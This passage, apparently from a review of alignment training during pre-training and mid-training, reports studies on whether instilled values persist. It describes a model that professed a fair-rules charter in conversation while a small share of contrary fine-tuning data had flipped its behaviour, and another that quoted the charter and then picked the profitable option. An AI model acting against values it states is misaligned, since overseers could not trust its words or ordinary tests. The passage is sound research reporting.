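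Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for where such effects break down. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and its motive is either to follow a charter of fair rules or to profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about one motive or the other. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same answer. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

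The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still state the rules and defended them in conversation about as readily as before, so an ordinary chat test would not have revealed the change. Similar reversals occurred with smaller models and with different amounts of mid-training.

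Another experiment tested rules that the documents described but fine-tuning never demonstrated. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without worked examples. A different model, trained with reinforcement learning instead of SFT, showed a much weaker preference for the charter. When it reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues didn't test preference training on human comparisons. They ran most conditions only once, in an artificial setting, and they expect that leading companies have better methods.

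### The costs of starting early

Experiments that train from random weights take a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' full runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the base model of the larger Olmo 3 took more than 1.1 million. A company could hardly repeat a run of that size to compare four versions of its moral-education data. It can instead test the data on small models or add it late to an existing checkpoint, but results from small models may not hold at larger scale, and adding the data late gives up any benefit that comes only from an early start.

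Developers also have to choose the values before they can see how the finished model behaves. If they later decide that the refusals were too strict, they may have to train against behavior the model learned from hundreds of billions of tokens. When alignment follows pre-training, they can go back to the base model and change a much smaller dataset. Tags offer some flexibility, since a developer can decide at generation time whether to use them, but only for qualities that somebody labelled in advance.

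Supporters of early alignment want its effects to last, but this could also make mistakes hard to correct. An ideal model would keep its refusals while learning mathematics and change them when developers deliberately trained it to. Maini and colleagues tested whether refusals survive mathematics training, with good results. Baines and colleagues found that a few contrary examples could redirect values learned in mid-training. This could help developers correct mistakes, but it also means that errors in fine-tuning data could change a model's values. None of these studies tests both persistence and ease of correction in the same model.

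Losing useful knowledge is a serious problem with broad filtering, but much less of a problem with the alternatives. Conditional training keeps the harmful text, rewriting keeps much of its information, and adding documents removes nothing. Developers can still filter out narrow technical knowledge that they don't want a model to have at all.

Nobody has published a controlled test of early alignment at frontier scale. Such a test would pre-train a leading model with and without the added data, then put both versions through the same later stages. The largest models trained from random weights in these studies have 6.9 billion parameters, and their training ended with DPO. The experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic used much more capable models but added the documents after pre-training. It is therefore unknown whether values introduced at the start would last through months of reinforcement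 learning on long tasks, or whether developers could still change those values if they turned out to be wrong.
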